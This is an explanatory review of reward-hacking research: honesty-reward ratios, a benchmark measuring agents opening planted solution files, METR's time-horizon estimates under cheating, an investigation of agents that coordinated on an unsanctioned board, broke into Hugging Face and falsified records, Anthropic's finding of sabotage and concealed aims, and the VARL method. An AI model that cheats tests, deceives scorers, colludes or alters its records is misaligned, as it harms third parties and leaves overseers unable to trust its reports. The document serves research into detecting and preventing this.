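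Suppose the bluff earns b, a valid counterexample earns r, and the model's counterexamples are valid with probability p. Reporting a bug then earns pr on average, so training should favour honesty when pr is greater than b. One of the code models found valid counterexamples in 73.5% of its attempts. If both rewards were 1, it would earn 1 by bluffing and 0.735 on average by reporting a bug. The reward for a counterexample would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct" to remove the incentive to bluff.

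Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two code models, on logic puzzles, and on school mathematics problems that the model could decline to answer. Honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run with pr/b above 1. Some runs slightly below 1 also recovered, because the model's attempts improved quickly enough to earn more reward than bluffing. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. In a control, the honest verdict earned a reward at random with the same initial probability, so improving brought no extra reward, and honesty collapsed in all four runs.

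Raising the reward for finding bugs also made the two code models too ready to report them. At a ratio of 3, they recognised correct programs as correct only 45% and 52% of the time.

The researchers propose starting with a generous reward for honest answers and reducing it once the model is more skilled. They tested this on harder logic puzzles with a final ratio of 0.92. Models trained in two stages stayed at least 67% honest. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and none of them was more than 47% honest after 160 steps.

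### How often current agents use a leaked solution

These experiments created the opportunity to cheat and often the habit as well. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured how often existing agents take such an opportunity. Terminal Bench is a set of 89 coding and system administration tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The study gave each task an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. Software recorded every time an agent opened these files, so no person or other model had to judge the agent's intentions.

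They ran five agents under five sets of instructions, collecting 2,225 traces, of which 2,183 were completed runs. Agents opened the planted files in 16.4% of completed runs. The rates varied widely with the model and the instruction:

| Model | No added instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using an information leak | Do not access solution or test files | Do not read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
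| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Across the first four models combined, a general warning cut the rate from 33% to 18%, and a warning about a leak cut it to 4%. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because developers can forbid an exploit by name only if they already know about it.

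Gemini 3.1 Pro responded much less. Its rate was higher with the general warning than without it, but each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs, so the 12-point difference could be due to chance. Its rate of 16.3% when told not to read the folder is harder to attribute to chance. GLM-5.2 sometimes took the same instruction very literally. In one trace, it ran the solution and test scripts, then reasoned that it had been forbidden to read them but not to run them.

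The rates with no added instruction need some caution. The folder's README lists its contents as reference solutions and tests, but the published text includes no instruction to stay out, so an agent exploring an unfamiliar project might reasonably look inside. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had found the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The benchmark still counts this as a hack, but it misses any exploit that does not involve the planted files, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound.

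Among tasks with a general warning, agents hacked more often on the hard ones. In half of the runs with hacks, the first came in the first quarter of the run, so many agents opened the files early rather than as a last resort.

The same models hack at very different rates on other benchmarks. Roth and colleagues ran all of them except Gemini on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by ignoring what the task says. The models did so on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking, no model's rate exceeded 2%. The ranking also changed, with GLM-5.2 hacking the most of the four on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and the least on ImpossibleBench.

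### How cheating changes a measure of ability

Reward hacking also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

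| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four tasks are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these figures shows how the model would have done on the four tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Counting them as failures probably understates its ability, because it might have solved some of them.

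GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. It sometimes obtained information about hidden tests, and in one case it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the rate. It does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems.

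METR published the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in software and retrieve a secret string as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research.

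The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many agents had tasks that could not be completed as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents on the board soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without exploiting that weakness. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the strings and fail any agent that had used another route, so they looked for ways to make a false success look genuine. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack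 on Hugging Face grew out of this work and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer operated, rather than to steal answers.

OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so a string obtained by the forbidden route would have passed. The agents put most of their effort into deceiving a check that was not running. This is odd for reward hacking, because agents aiming only for the actual score could have submitted the strings and stopped.

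At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified results, and the falsifications the investigators found were all small tests. The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They joined because it might help the group find a way past the scorer, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

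These findings come from messages and records of the agents' reasoning. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

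The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. An agent rewarded thousands of times for satisfying automatic scorers might learn to study the scorer whenever a task looks impossible. One OpenAI researcher also pointed out that agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed requests on the board. Both explanations are plausible, but the records of one incident cannot confirm either, because they show only what the trained models did and not which rewards led to it.

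The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Investigators could test copies of the model saved at different points in training, or train similar models with and without opportunities to hack and compare how they behave in other settings.

### Anthropic's experiment on wider misbehaviour

Researchers at Anthropic had already tried the second approach in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They started with a model that had only learned to predict text and told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents describing these cheats. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, selected because the cheats worked on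 them.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in situations where nobody had rewarded it for doing so. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it produced reasoning about how to hide its real aims. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

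Three changes helped: preventing the model from cheating, using a wider range of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The third, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts. This suggests that rewarding the cheating was not harmful by itself. What the model carried over to other situations seems to have depended on whether it had learned to cheat with permission or against its instructions.

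The researchers made cheating unusually easy to learn by supplying blatant exploits and choosing tasks on which those exploits worked. Ordinary training may contain fewer opportunities to cheat and milder shortcuts, such as special-cased answers, which might not have the same effect. The study therefore shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does so in normal training.

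Part of this objection has become weaker because newer models don't need to be told about exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol found several without being given a list by METR. But that doesn't show that the model would also have sabotaged unrelated work. The Hugging Face incident can't settle that question either, because nobody outside OpenAI has compared its agents with similar ones trained without opportunities to hack.

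### Adding demonstrations to the reward

Preventing cheating requires information about quality that the tests leave out, which can come from audits or demonstrations. A person's bug fix usually changes a few lines and leaves the tests alone, so demonstrations can teach these habits even if no one has written them into the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with tests in a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning).

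VARL adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, the method from the kart case that rewards a policy for fooling a classifier. The classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability D that an output is a demonstration rather than the policy's own work. For a demonstration y_d and a policy output y, both responding to prompt x, its loss is

−log D(φ(y_d), x) − log(1 − D(φ(y), x)).

The function φ selects what the discriminator sees. For code, it removes the model's reasoning and keeps the finished program. The policy then trains with GRPO on the reward

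R = (1 if the tests pass, 0 otherwise) × D(φ(y), x).

The two models train together. If demonstrations have a certain feature with probability ρ and the policy's outputs have it with probability π, the best possible discriminator gives outputs with that feature a score of

D = ρ/(ρ + π).

Suppose people fix a bug with a small edit 80% of the time and rewrite the program 20% of the time, while the policy does the reverse. A small edit then scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 and a rewrite scores 0.2. If both pass the tests, the small edit gets four times the reward. As the policy shifts towards small edits, both scores move towards 0.5, which they reach when the policy has the same 80/20 split as people.

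VARL multiplies the two rewards, so an output that looks human but fails the tests gets nothing. The policy can therefore increase its reward by passing more often than its demonstrators, as long as its programs still resemble theirs. If the rewards were added instead, an obvious hack with a D of almost zero would still get 1 for passing the tests, whereas under VARL it gets almost nothing.

### What VARL changed

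Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on bugs in Python programs written for programming competitions, using 22,000 training examples, each with a human fix. VARL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone achieved, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. The model trained only on tests tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in its prompt not to.

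Ordinary imitation produced small edits without much improvement in accuracy, and training on the discriminator's score alone gave a similar result. It is easier to see the size of an edit in a demonstration than to see why it fixes the bug.

For story writing, a language model judge replaced the tests. VARL raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone raised it slightly more, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix of tones.

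The most direct test of reward hacking used Countdown-Code, a version of the number puzzle from the kart and distillation cases. The model receives a solution file and a test file, and has to return both. It is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but the reward is based on the test it returns, so it can pass by altering that test. The researchers measured true accuracy with the original test.

The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than from people, and 10% of them were hacks. A 3-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate them. After further training on the flawed reward alone, it stopped doing the arithmetic and altered the test instead. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the original test, and only 1% of outputs were hacks. The hacking rate rose briefly around step 30, then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks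 became common among the policy's outputs, the discriminator learned to recognise them as coming from the policy.

Even with a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the imitation-trained model, more than 96% of outputs were hacks at every penalty strength tested. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the imitation-trained model hacks 10% of the time, as its demonstrators did, and solves 20% of the puzzles it attempts honestly. Its average reward is 0.28. A policy that always hacks earns 1, and if its hacks look like the original model's hacks, its KL divergence is only log 10, or about 2.3. The strongest penalty in the experiment was 0.01 times the divergence, so it subtracted only 0.023 from the reward and left a gain of about 0.7. A much stronger penalty would discourage hacking but would also limit how far the policy could improve at the arithmetic.

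### Why the discriminator is not a complete remedy

The formula for the best discriminator explains why VARL discourages frequent hacking, but it doesn't explain a rate as low as 1%. If hacks made up 90% of the policy's passing outputs and 10% of the demonstrations, a hack would score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest solution 0.9, so training would favour honest solutions. But if hacks made up only 1% of the policy's passing outputs and the demonstrations stayed at 10%, a hack would score 0.91 and an honest solution 0.48. A perfect discriminator would then encourage the policy to hack more, because hacks would be more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's passing outputs.

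The low rate must be partly due to how the discriminator was trained. Half of its examples of the policy's work came from a store of outputs from the whole run, including the burst of hacking around step 30, so it may have kept treating hacks as typical of the policy long after they became rare. The experiment did not test this explanation, so it is uncertain whether VARL would do as well with a different training schedule or with more hacks among the demonstrations.

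Damani and colleagues do not claim that the method will always prevent reward hacking. They say that training a policy and a discriminator together can be unstable, and that careful engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable. The method also needs both a moderate number of demonstrations and a verifiable reward, and they leave settings with few demonstrations or noisy verifiers to future work.

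A discriminator can penalise only the hacks that look different from the demonstrations. An altered test stands out if most demonstrators left the tests alone. A leap-year function that fails on 1900 is harder to catch, because it looks like a program a person might have written. To reject it, someone would need to add a test for 1900 or read the code closely enough to notice the mistake.
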